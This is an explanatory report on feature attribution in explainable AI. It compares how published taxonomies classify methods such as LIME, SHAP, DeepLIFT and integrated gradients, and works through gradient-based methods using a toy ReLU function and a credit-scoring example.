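# Classifying feature attribution methods in explainable AI by explanation type and mechanism

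## What a feature attribution is and what there is to classify

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. When a bank's model turns down a loan application, a feature attribution scores each field of the application (income, existing debts, length of credit history). When a model labels a photograph "fireboat", every pixel gets a score, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap. Feature attribution is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. People mostly want it for neural networks, whose outputs depend on so many learned numbers that nobody can follow the calculation by reading them.

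*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) treats attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms for the same scores. The labels for the methods cause more confusion, because "gradient-based", "counterfactual", "heatmap" and "model-agnostic" describe different kinds of things. To see why, we need a rough picture of what a network computes.

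### A network as a function

A trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers and, for present purposes, returns one number. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, trained a small three-layer network to study how people read explanations. It takes six facts about an applicant for a higher credit-card limit and returns a score for how likely approval is. One applicant, whom the researchers call Alex, scored 31. Alex's six facts are the input x = (x1, ..., x6), and f(x) = 31. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories has a thousand outputs, but an attribution concerns one at a time, so f then stands for the score of the chosen category.

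Each entry of x is a feature. A feature need not be something the user entered, because several layers of processing can come between the user's entries and the model's input features (ISO/IEC technical specification on explainability, 2025). Some methods group features and score whole words or patches of an image.

The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The most important of these functions here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The forward pass is the computation that runs from the input through the layers to the output.

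The backward pass produces the gradient. Suppose Alex's on-time payment rate went up by one percentage point, with everything else unchanged, and the score went up by 0.4. The slope of the score with respect to that feature would be roughly 0.4 points per percentage point. The gradient is the list of such slopes, one per feature, except that each refers to a vanishingly small change rather than a whole percentage point. To find them, the computer uses the chain rule of calculus. It starts at the output and works back layer by layer, multiplying the slopes along each route and adding up the products. One backward pass yields the slope for every feature, whether there are six or a million. Training uses the same routine to work out how to adjust the weights, while an explanation uses the slopes with respect to the inputs.

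A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so its slopes are the coefficients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the gradient the natural analogue of those coefficients for a deep network. But a network's slopes, unlike a linear model's, change from one input to the next, so the slope at Alex's record may not hold for an applicant with a somewhat better one.

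### Attribution, baseline, completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a vector (a1, ..., an) in which ai is the contribution of feature xi to the prediction f(x), relative to a second input x′ that they call the baseline. The definition leaves open what "contribution" means, and most of the differences between methods come from how they define it. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) define a feature attribution method more broadly, as any mapping that takes an input and a model and returns one number per feature. Even a method that gave every applicant six zeros would qualify. This definition separates what an attribution is from what makes one good, and they write that there is still no consensus on the second question.

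The baseline is needed because people assign blame by comparison. To blame a low on-time payment rate for Alex's credit denial, one has to compare with a case in which the low rate is absent. But a network built for six inputs cannot run on five, so the missing value is filled in from the baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of features. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image networks and an embedding vector of zeros for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists the population average, records drawn from the training data, and blurred copies of the image as common choices.

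None of these is automatically neutral. An all-zero credit record describes someone who has no loans and has never paid on time, which makes it an unusual comparison for Alex. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they used an all-zero image because zero is the background of those pictures. For DNA sequences, they used either the expected frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

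Once there is a baseline, one can ask for the scores to add up. Completeness is the property that

a1 + a2 + ... + an = f(x) − f(x′),

so that the attribution shares out the whole difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. (Shrikumar and colleagues call it "summation-to-delta".) Suppose the average applicant scores 55. Alex scored 31, so a complete attribution against the average applicant has to hand out −24 points among the six features. Against a strong applicant who scores 80, it has to hand out −49. Neither total is the wrong one; they belong to different comparisons.

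Completeness fixes only the total. Infinitely many sets of six numbers sum to −24, and the main task is choosing among them. Not every method satisfies completeness. The bare gradient uses no baseline, and its entries need not sum to any particular value because they have different units, such as points per percentage point and points per loan.

### One refusal, several explanations

Now suppose the bank refuses Alex. Feature scores are one of the explanations it could offer. For example, the bank could say that the on-time payment rate took off 15 points and the number of loans another 12.

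It could show past applicants instead. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a loan officer who checks a model's recommendation about one applicant by looking at similar people who received the same decision. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a later account of the same IBM toolkit, includes a demonstration screen that lists customers who resemble an applicant named Robert, shows whether they repaid, and highlights the values they share with him.

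The bank could instead give the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Arya and colleagues have in mind a refused applicant, who mostly wants to know what to do differently next time.

These explanations give different information. Xuan and colleagues gave nine people without training in machine learning three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time: feature scores, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The participants then had to say which features had mattered most, whether a given value had helped or hurt, which way the score would move if that value rose, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation supports all four answers, but the participants mostly answered anyway. Seven of the nine took the features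 in the counterfactual to be the most important ones, and four read the feature scores as directions for change.

Nine people are too few for the proportions to mean much, but both inferences are invalid however many people make them. A feature can appear in the smallest change because its value is close to a threshold, even if another feature lowered the score far more. Alex's current number of loans lowered the score relative to a baseline, but this does not show what one more loan would do.

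### Four things a label can describe

The explanation type is what the explanation consists of, such as feature scores, similar past applicants, counterfactuals, rules ("refuse if the on-time rate is below 80%") or concepts. A concept is an idea people recognize, such as stripes in a picture, that researchers locate inside the network.

The mechanism is the computation that extracts the explanation from the model. To get feature scores for Alex, an analyst could use a gradient-based method, which runs the backward pass and reads off the slopes. A propagation-rule method also goes backward through the network, but it replaces the ordinary derivative with rules that pass shares of the output (its "relevance") down to the inputs. A perturbation-based method changes or removes parts of Alex's record and measures the effect on the model's output.

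The target quantity is the mathematical quantity that a method is meant to compute, as opposed to the procedure for computing it. Of the four, it is the least familiar and the easiest to confuse with mechanism. Different mechanisms can compute the same target quantity. For example, a backward pass gives the slope of Alex's score with respect to the on-time payment rate. Nudging the rate by a tiny amount, running the network again and dividing the change in score by the size of the nudge gives the same slope, up to a small numerical error. The same mechanism can also compute different target quantities. Replacing the rate with the population average and replacing it with zero are the same mechanism, but the resulting changes in score are different quantities because the baseline has changed.

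Sarpong and Commey list five choices that determine what an attribution measures: the baseline; the value function, which is the rule for what the model outputs when only some of the features are present; the path from baseline to input; how the method varies the input; and what the method conserves as it passes scores back through the network. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

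Finally, the output format is how the result is presented to a person. Alex's six numbers could appear as a bar chart, a table or a sentence in a letter. A heatmap is also a format, although people often use the word as if it named a method. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of other surveys, calls the type of information in an explanation "mostly independent" of its presentation. The ISO/IEC specification covers technical approaches in a separate clause, but its list of "forms of explanation" combines format and type, with numeric, visual and textual forms next to example-based ones. Published taxonomies differ a good deal on such points.

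Three further distinctions turn up in nearly all of them:

- A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as Alex's 31, and a global one describes how the model behaves in general.
- A post hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training, whereas a built-in one comes from the model's own design, as with a decision tree small enough to read.
- A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method needs access to its internals or works only for certain architectures.

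The feature attributions discussed here are local and post hoc. Whether they are model-agnostic depends on the mechanism, because a backward pass requires access to the network's internals, while rerunning the network on altered inputs does not.

### A small function for comparing methods

Real networks are too large to check by hand, so it helps to have one that is not. Shrikumar and colleagues drew a tiny network with two inputs and a single ReLU, which amounts to the function

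f(x1, x2) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2).

Take the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). At the baseline the ReLU receives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 and lets it through, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0. At the input it receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and turns it into 0, so the output is 1 − 0 = 1. Here is what happens in between, when both inputs grow together:

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) | f(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
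| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. This is usually called saturation. For example, a lender might count two kinds of evidence that an applicant can repay, and disregard any further evidence once there is enough. The input (1, 1) lies well inside the flat region. Since the output rises from 0 to 1 overall, a complete attribution must give x1 and x2 scores that sum to 1. Methods differ in whether they distribute this total and in how they split it between the two inputs.

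In the loan case, too, the finished explanation shows little about how it was made. A bar chart of six scores looks the same whether the scores came from a backward pass or from hundreds of altered applications. Xuan and colleagues remark that many of the technical properties that limit what one may conclude "are not apparent from the explanation itself". A useful classification would have to get around this problem. Can we infer how an explanation was made from what it looks like, or predict what it will look like from how it was made?

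## How published taxonomies sort explanation methods and where they conflict

Most surveys of explainable AI include a taxonomy, and Speith (2022) knew of six papers from 2021 alone that presented one. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Speith describes them as a representative selection, not a systematic review. The eleven papers broadly shared only the distinctions between local and global, post hoc and built-in, and model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Beyond these, they sorted methods in four different ways.

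### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Samek and Müller (2019) sort methods mostly by how they extract information from a model, which Speith calls functioning and this report calls mechanism. One category covers methods that explain with local perturbations, which are slight changes to the input. Another, "leveraging structure", covers methods that exploit some property of the particular kind of model, for example by reading a neural network's gradients. A third, meta-explanation, covers combining explanations from other methods into a better one. Speith thinks a list like this is most useful to people who want to develop new methods.

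McDermid and colleagues (2021) sort methods mostly by result, which is close to explanation type. Their categories are feature importance, examples and surrogate models, which are simple models (such as linear ones) fitted to imitate the network. Speith recommends this arrangement to people choosing a method for an application, since they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. For instance, a bank that wants to show applicants similar cases can look under examples.

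Vilone and Longo (2021) classify each method on several separate dimensions, which Speith calls the conceptual approach. Besides the three common distinctions, they record the type of problem the model solves and the output format (numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed), with special emphasis on the format. Dimensions can always be added, and Sokol and Flach, whom Speith puts in the same group, use more than thirty. Speith objects that a taxonomy with that many no longer gives an overview.

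Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) combine several criteria in one tree. The top levels separate built-in from post hoc explanation and model-agnostic from model-specific methods. The bottom level lists explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side. Suppose an analyst explains Alex's score of 31 by fitting a linear model to the network's behaviour near Alex's record, then plots the six coefficients as a bar chart. The linear model is a simplification, the coefficients are feature scores, the chart is visual, and the explanation is local because it concerns one applicant. It belongs in all four categories, although listing them on one level suggests that a method fits only one. Some taxonomies of this kind also leave visual and local explanations off the model-specific side of the tree. Speith finds no basis for that,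 because gradient-based methods are model-specific, often explain a single output, and can show the explanation as a heatmap.

Speith's distinction between functioning and result is unclear in places. Speith takes "explaining with surrogates" from Samek and Müller's list and classes it as a result, because perturbing a model can produce a surrogate. Examples appear under both headings. Speith concedes in a footnote that meta-explanation could be called a product instead of a way of functioning, and notes that English words ending in "-ion" can mean either a process or its product. This ambiguity in "explanation" and "attribution" probably accounts for some of the confusion in the field.

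### The same methods under different headings

Speith then checked how five of the surveys classify seven well-known methods. Two of the five, Angelov and colleagues (2021) and Belle and Papantonis (2021), use mixed taxonomies like that of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT, and Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients. LIME fits a surrogate model near one input. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) uses special rules to pass relevance back from the output. SHAP scores features with Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) scores how much a concept such as stripes matters to a category.

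| Method | Samek and Müller | McDermid and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | Angelov and colleagues | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | leveraging structure | feature importance (perturbation-based) | feature relevance | – | visual |
| Integrated gradients | local perturbations | feature importance (gradient-based) | feature relevance | – | visual |
| LIME | surrogates | feature importance (perturbation-based) | simplification | surrogate model | mixed |
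| LRP | leveraging structure | – | – | pixel-based | visual |
| SHAP | – | feature importance (perturbation-based) | feature relevance | feature-oriented | numerical |
| TCAV | meta-explanation | – | – | concept model | numerical |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | example-based | local explanation | – | – |

Some of these conflicts are only differences in vocabulary. "Simplification" and "surrogate model" are names for one category, and "feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance" are names for another. Merging the synonyms reduces LIME's three headings to two. Both are correct, because LIME fits a surrogate model and reports that model's coefficients as feature scores. McDermid and colleagues' extra label, "perturbation-based", is also correct, because LIME alters the input to get data for the fit.

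The row for counterfactuals similarly mixes up two questions. A counterfactual explanation is local because it concerns one decision. It also presents a complete altered application, which a reader can take as an example of an applicant the bank would have accepted. For TCAV, "concept model" describes what the scores are about, while "meta-explanation" presumably refers to how it adds up a network's sensitivities over many inputs.

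DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are a harder case, because here two surveys answer the same question, how the method works, and give opposite answers. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under perturbations and DeepLIFT under model structure. Yet each of the four filings is defensible:

- DeepLIFT resembles a perturbation because it works with the whole change between the baseline and the input, and not with a slope at one point.
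- It leverages structure because it shares out that change by passing contributions backward through the layers.
- Integrated gradients is gradient-based because it builds its scores out of gradients.
- It resembles a perturbation because it takes those gradients at a series of altered inputs between the baseline and the real one.

Both methods use elements of each mechanism, and the surveys classify them by different elements. McDermid and colleagues consider whether a method measures slopes or finite changes, while Samek and Müller consider whether it evaluates the network at a range of altered inputs. Both criteria are reasonable, but a reader who consulted only one survey would think that "perturbation-based" had a settled meaning.

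Vilone and Longo's column classifies DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP as visual but SHAP as numerical, although all four return one number per feature. Anyone can plot SHAP scores or print a table of integrated gradients, so the column mostly records how people usually display each method's scores. Speith included it to illustrate that output format depends on neither functioning nor result.

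### Søgaard's two dimensions

*Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2022) reviews ten taxonomies and concludes that each is redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Carvalho and colleagues (2019) redundantly distinguish explanations produced inside the model from those produced after it, then repeat the distinction as intrinsic versus post hoc. Das and colleagues (2020) divide methods into gradient-based and perturbation-based, which leaves out the many methods that are neither. Kotonya and Toni (2020) use three classes: attention-based explanations, rule discovery and summarization. The first is defined by a part of the model, the attention weights, which are numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word. The second is defined by the form of the explanation, so a method that derives rules from attention weights belongs in both.

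Søgaard compared how the taxonomies label methods as local or global and as intrinsic or post hoc. Only six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and the taxonomies classified four of them inconsistently. Speith found that nearly everyone uses these distinctions, so authors can evidently agree on a distinction and still disagree about which side a method falls on. For example, most call LIME local, but Das and colleagues call it both local and global, since one can run it on many inputs and aggregate the results.

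Søgaard considers the distinction between intrinsic and post hoc methods flawed because "post hoc" means after the model has produced its output when the method is local, but after training when it is global. He also has doubts about "model-specific", because a method that works on every current model may not work on the next kind.

His own taxonomy starts from the functions that make up a method. He treats a method as something that takes a model and a sample of inputs, and builds it out of three kinds of function:

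- A forward function runs the model on the inputs, possibly after altering or deleting parts of them, and returns the values at its layers.
- A backward function sends gradients, relevance scores or similar quantities back through the model.
- An inductive function fits a new set of parameters by minimizing an error over the model and the sample.

A method is global if it includes at least one inductive function and local otherwise. It is backward if it contains a backward function and forward otherwise. These two distinctions give four categories. Plain gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are local and backward. Reading attention weights is local and forward.

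This settles the dispute over integrated gradients with a tie-break. The method evaluates the network at altered inputs, but any method that uses a backward function is classified as backward.

LIME is hard to classify even here. It fits the parameters of a linear model by minimizing an error, which is what an inductive function does, and Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example of such a function. LIME should therefore be global under his definition, but he lists it as local. This is probably because, as he explains when discussing the definition, global methods typically need a representative sample of data, whereas local ones can work from a single input. LIME needs only Alex's record, because it generates its own sample around it. If so, Søgaard is classifying LIME by whether it needs outside data, which his definition doesn't mention. Influence functions, which estimate how much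 each training example affected an output, are also hard to classify. Søgaard puts them with the forward methods, although the usual calculation relies on gradients.

He leaves the form of the output out of the taxonomy. He points out that LIME can yield coefficients, rules, visualizations or aggregate statistics, so form is independent of the method and should not be used to classify it. His "form" covers both what an explanation consists of (coefficients or rules) and how it is displayed (a visualization), so he excludes explanation type along with output format.

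Yet he also makes a claim about explanation type. He thinks a good taxonomy should let people establish facts about whole classes of methods at once, and one fact he offers is that local backward methods always produce feature attributions. He calls this an empirical observation that follows "naturally, but not necessarily" from the way a backward pass returns quantities for the input. The claim is that mechanism predicts explanation type, so people need explanation types to state it or look for exceptions. He also claims that no method in one of the four cells can be equivalent to a method in another.

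### Speith's remedy

Speith's proposed taxonomy instead keeps the dimensions of the conceptual approach and adds two more, functioning and result. Functioning can be structure leveraging, perturbations, architecture modification or meta-explanation, and result can be feature relevance, surrogate models or examples. The categories in many of the dimensions aren't mutually exclusive, and Speith explicitly allows several labels under result. LIME is therefore classified as post hoc, model-agnostic and local, working by perturbation and resulting in both a surrogate model and feature relevance. This classification includes all the labels that other surveys disagree on, most of them under separate dimensions.

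Allowing several labels works well for LIME, and unlike under Søgaard's scheme, the bank that wants examples can still look for them. (Speith would like somebody to build a searchable database of methods on this plan, with decision trees to guide people to a suitable one.) For DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, allowing several labels removes the conflict, but we learn little from the labels. If both methods contain a perturbation and exploit the network's structure, they get the same two labels. Søgaard's scheme has the same drawback because it puts both methods in one cell, so a developer couldn't use either scheme to learn how they differ.

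Sarpong and Commey can distinguish integrated gradients from DeepLIFT because they list the mathematical choices on which each method depends. Both methods need a baseline, but integrated gradients also depends on the path from the baseline to the input, and DeepLIFT on a rule for what it conserves as it passes scores back. Their survey has a much narrower scope, though. It covers only local additive attributions and mostly leaves out counterfactuals, examples and concepts, so it can't do what Speith wants a taxonomy to do.

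Speith's result dimension has a worse problem: three results are too few, regardless of how many labels a method may have. To resolve the disagreements about counterfactuals and TCAV, Speith classifies both under feature relevance and suggests subcategories for the kind of feature, with ready-made inputs for counterfactuals and user-defined concepts for TCAV. This separates the two methods but groups counterfactuals with ordinary feature scores, since both concern ready-made inputs such as Alex's number of loans. That grouping encourages readers to mistake a counterfactual for a list of the most important features, as most of Xuan and colleagues' participants did.

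The proposed output formats also overlap with explanation types, because they include rules and models alongside textual and visual formats. A rule such as "refuse if the on-time rate is below 80%" can appear as a sentence or a diagram, so it is a kind of content rather than a way of presenting it. Under this scheme, a surrogate model can count as a result, a format, or both.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

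Later surveys have not settled on either remedy. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, include Score-CAM in a table of common gradient-based methods, although it uses no gradients. Score-CAM belongs to the class activation mapping family, whose members build a heatmap from the patterns detected by a late layer of an image network. Grad-CAM, a widely used member, uses gradients to weight each pattern. Score-CAM instead weights each pattern by its contribution to the prediction score, which is meant to avoid the noise in gradients. In a note under another table, Mumuni and Mumuni acknowledge that Score-CAM and some related methods "do not strictly use gradients".

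Score-CAM is classed as gradient-based because it was developed from Grad-CAM and produces similar heatmaps. Classifying methods by descent is reasonable, but "gradient-based" then no longer describes a mechanism, and readers who rely on the label will be misled about practical matters such as computation. A gradient normally takes one backward pass, whereas Score-CAM has to rerun the network for each activation map.

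The table with the note divides attribution methods into gradient-based, model-agnostic and attention, which are three different kinds of category. "Gradient-based" describes a mechanism, "model-agnostic" (the opposite of model-specific) describes a degree of access to the model, and "attention" names a part of the model. The paper also mentions that some studies count gradient-based methods as model-agnostic, but disagrees because their implementation depends on the model. In such a study, LIME and integrated gradients would both fit under "model-agnostic".

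Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, say they group methods by "the underlying mechanism used to derive explanations", but their four categories (interpretable, example-based, knowledge-based and feature-based) are mostly explanation types. They use mechanism only to divide the feature-based methods into perturbation and backpropagation. Influence functions are classed as example-based, so they have no mechanism label even though they use the same backward pass as the feature-based gradient methods. Anchors, which produces if-then rules, is also classed as example-based because the taxonomy has no category for rules.

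Medical taxonomies, if anything, mix sorting criteria even more. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) cover more than a hundred studies of AI systems that read images of tissue. They place each method on three independent axes, including one called "type", which separates model-specific from model-agnostic methods. They then sort the same methods into five families: backpropagation-based, perturbation-based, feature-based, concept-based and example-based. The perturbation and feature families rest on different criteria, so LIME goes into the first and SHAP into the second, although McDermid and colleagues had given the two methods the same label.

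Innani and colleagues treat feature-based methods as a separate family because the scores attach to things a pathologist recognizes, such as cells and glands, and not to raw pixels. They also put attention in the backpropagation family "for organisational convenience", while stating that a model computes attention in its forward pass. However, separating feature-based methods from perturbation methods also separates two warnings about what to put in place of removed input, so someone who reads only about feature-based methods misses one of them. Under perturbation, they warn that blanking out part of a slide creates something that isn't tissue and distorts the scores. Under feature-based methods, they warn that SHAP's reliability depends on how the analyst samples the background data.

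Other medical reviews divide the field differently. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* notes that existing surveys lack a consensus and adopts commonly used categories, such as gradient, perturbation, surrogate and concept-based methods, all on one level. *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence for brain tumor MRI* uses "feature attribution" for SHAP and LIME, and "saliency visualization" for Grad-CAM, saliency maps and attention maps. These two categories overlap, because a gradient saliency map assigns a number to each pixel and is therefore also a feature attribution.

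*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* first sorts methods by output format. One of its classes is "visual explanation methods", which it divides into backpropagation and perturbation. It formally defines such a method as a function that takes an input of d numbers and returns an output of the same shape. This is the definition of a feature attribution, and it doesn't require the output to be visual. It covers Alex's six scores in a table as well as a brain scan in red and blue.

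*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) separates the categories more clearly than some other recent surveys. It uses four dimensions: scope, model dependence, timing and explanation type. The explanation types are feature importances, counterfactuals, rules, examples and concepts, so counterfactuals are kept apart from feature scores, which they were not in Speith's list. Popoola and Sheppard credit the four dimensions to Speith and to Schwalbe and Finzel, among others. Schwalbe and Finzel's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* is the survey of surveys, published in a journal in 2024. Popoola and Sheppard's categories are clear partly because they leave out Speith's functioning dimension, which covers how a method works and is where the worst conflicts were.

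Other authors still classify methods by mechanism. Elsayed, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtitle their taxonomy "An expanded taxonomy by mechanism and interpretability perspectives". Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, groups it with work by Cousineau and Dara (2025) on classifying or selecting techniques by mechanism and level of interpretability.

Zhong prefers to supplement such labels rather than improve them. A hybrid method can carry several valid labels at once, as when an analyst computes feature scores and uses them to choose which features to change in searching for a counterfactual. The labels "attribution" and "counterfactual" would both apply, but they wouldn't show that the attribution came first and guided the counterfactual search. Zhong therefore describes a method as a graph of operations, each with one of five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output,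 doing further analysis afterward, or combining the results. The graph shows which operations feed into which others, and a separate record keeps the evidence and assumptions behind each claim in the final explanation.

Drawing the graph takes much more work than choosing a category, and it is unclear whether two people would draw the same one. Zhong coded the example methods without independent coders and treats them as illustrations. Zhong suggests that a stronger evaluation would have independent annotators map unfamiliar methods onto the framework and would measure how far they agree. The surveys in Speith's table provide a similar but unplanned comparison for the older labels, and they differ on whether DeepLIFT works by perturbation.

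## Gradient-based attribution

One survey classifies integrated gradients as a gradient-based method, while another classifies it as a perturbation-based method. The method's formula shows why the surveys differ. The formulas also show that gradient-based methods measure two different things.

Suppose Alex pays on time 60% of the time, and the score rises by 0.4 points for each extra percentage point. The 0.4 measures sensitivity, meaning the effect of a small change. It doesn't measure how many of Alex's 31 points come from the payment record, or how much of the gap to the average applicant the record explains. Those questions require apportionment, which divides the output among the features. A feature can have high sensitivity and still explain none of the gap. This happens if Alex's income equals the baseline income, however steeply the score would rise with a higher income. *A General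 Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) makes much the same distinction, but calls sensitivity "local" and apportionment "global", although both concern a single prediction.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score S of one category. In a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight gives the ranking. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image I0 its score behaves almost as if it were:

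S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I0.

Simonyan and colleagues approximated the category score with a first-order Taylor expansion around the image, in which the weight w is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel values. Given the network, the image and the chosen category, one backward pass computes this gradient. A colour pixel has three gradient values (for red, green and blue), so they took the largest absolute value as the pixel's score. A high score means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the category score a lot.

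Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards the direction of the effect. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *SmoothGrad* that this can help with photographs, because a ball has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. A loan applicant, however, mostly needs to know whether increasing a feature would raise or lower their score.

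Gradients carry information about where objects are in an image. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects, even though their network had been trained only on category labels. In a 2013 competition, their boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on object locations.

The plain gradient does not explain the output where the function saturates. For example, f(x1, x2) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) is flat around the input (1, 1), so both slopes are 0 and the attribution is (0, 0). This correctly describes local sensitivity, but it does not show how much each input contributed to the output's increase from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1).

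### Gradient times input

The simplest way to turn a slope into a share of the output is to multiply it by the value of the feature:

ai = xi × ∂f/∂xi.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. In a linear model without a constant term, these products are exactly the features' contributions to the output. For a network, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They also show that the original rules of LRP reduce to gradient times input in many networks. In a later paper, Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the method therefore has a baseline of zero, even though the user never chose one.

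Alex pays on time 60% of the time, and the slope for that rate is 0.4. Gradient times input compares Alex with someone who never pays on time, so it gives the payment record 60 × 0.4 = 24 points. Compared with an average applicant, who pays on time 90% of the time, the same record gets (60 − 90) × 0.4 = −12 points. The choice of comparison therefore determines whether the record counts for or against Alex.

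In language models, the features are tokens (words or pieces of words), so the method uses their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as multiplying each number in a token's embedding by the slope of a target, such as the log-probability of the response, with respect to that number. The token's score is the sum of these products.

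Gradient times input satisfies completeness for ReLU networks without bias terms (constants that units add to their totals). In these networks, doubling the input doubles the output, and the products add up exactly to f(x). Most networks have bias terms, and so does the small function. At (1, 1) its slopes are 0, so gradient times input also gives (0, 0).

The method can also give an input far too much credit. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a single unit that computes max(0, x − 10). When x rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the output rises from 0 to only 0.01, but the score for x jumps from 0 to 10.01 because the slope changes from 0 to 1.

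Multiplying by the input also hides dark parts of an image. If black is encoded as 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so a heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Smilkov and colleagues add that an edge in the photograph can appear in the heatmap even if the gradients contain no edge. The heatmap looks sharper, but some of that sharpness comes from the photograph rather than the network.

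### SmoothGrad

Heatmaps of the plain gradient usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates too quickly to mean much, though the network may actually depend on scattered pixels. They gradually added noise to one image, keeping the total too small for people to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel changed considerably.

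SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise),

where M is the gradient map and each copy gets fresh random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The user chooses n and σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Their evidence was visual. They inspected 200 images and judged the maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. But a map can look tidier without being a better description of the network, and they acknowledge that they had no ground truth to check against.

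SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, averaged over a neighbourhood. It can help with saturation only if the noise reaches a part of the function that isn't flat. In the small function, the slopes are 1 wherever x1 + x2 is below 1, so SmoothGrad's expected score for each input is the probability that the noise lowers the sum from 2 to below 1. If the inputs range from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, this probability is about 0.0002. With fifty noisy copies, SmoothGrad would give scores of (0, 0) about 99 times in 100.

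With more noise, the samples would reach the slope, but more of them would be inputs that can't exist. If a pixel is already at full brightness, half of its noisy copies exceed the maximum. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to such out-of-range samples and puts the proportion of this "inherent noise" at about 12.6%.

### Integrated gradients

The slope of the small function is 0 at (1, 1), but it was 1 earlier on the way from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use this by collecting slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

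IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα.

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's value at the input minus its value at the baseline.

For the small function with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (α, α), and the ReLU receives 1 − 2α. While α is below 1/2 this is positive, so the slope with respect to x1 is 1. After that the slope is 0. Hence

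IG1 = (1 − 0) × (∫ from 0 to 1/2 of 1 dα + ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of 0 dα) = 0.5.

The calculation for x2 is identical. The attributions are (0.5, 0.5), which sum to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, as completeness requires.

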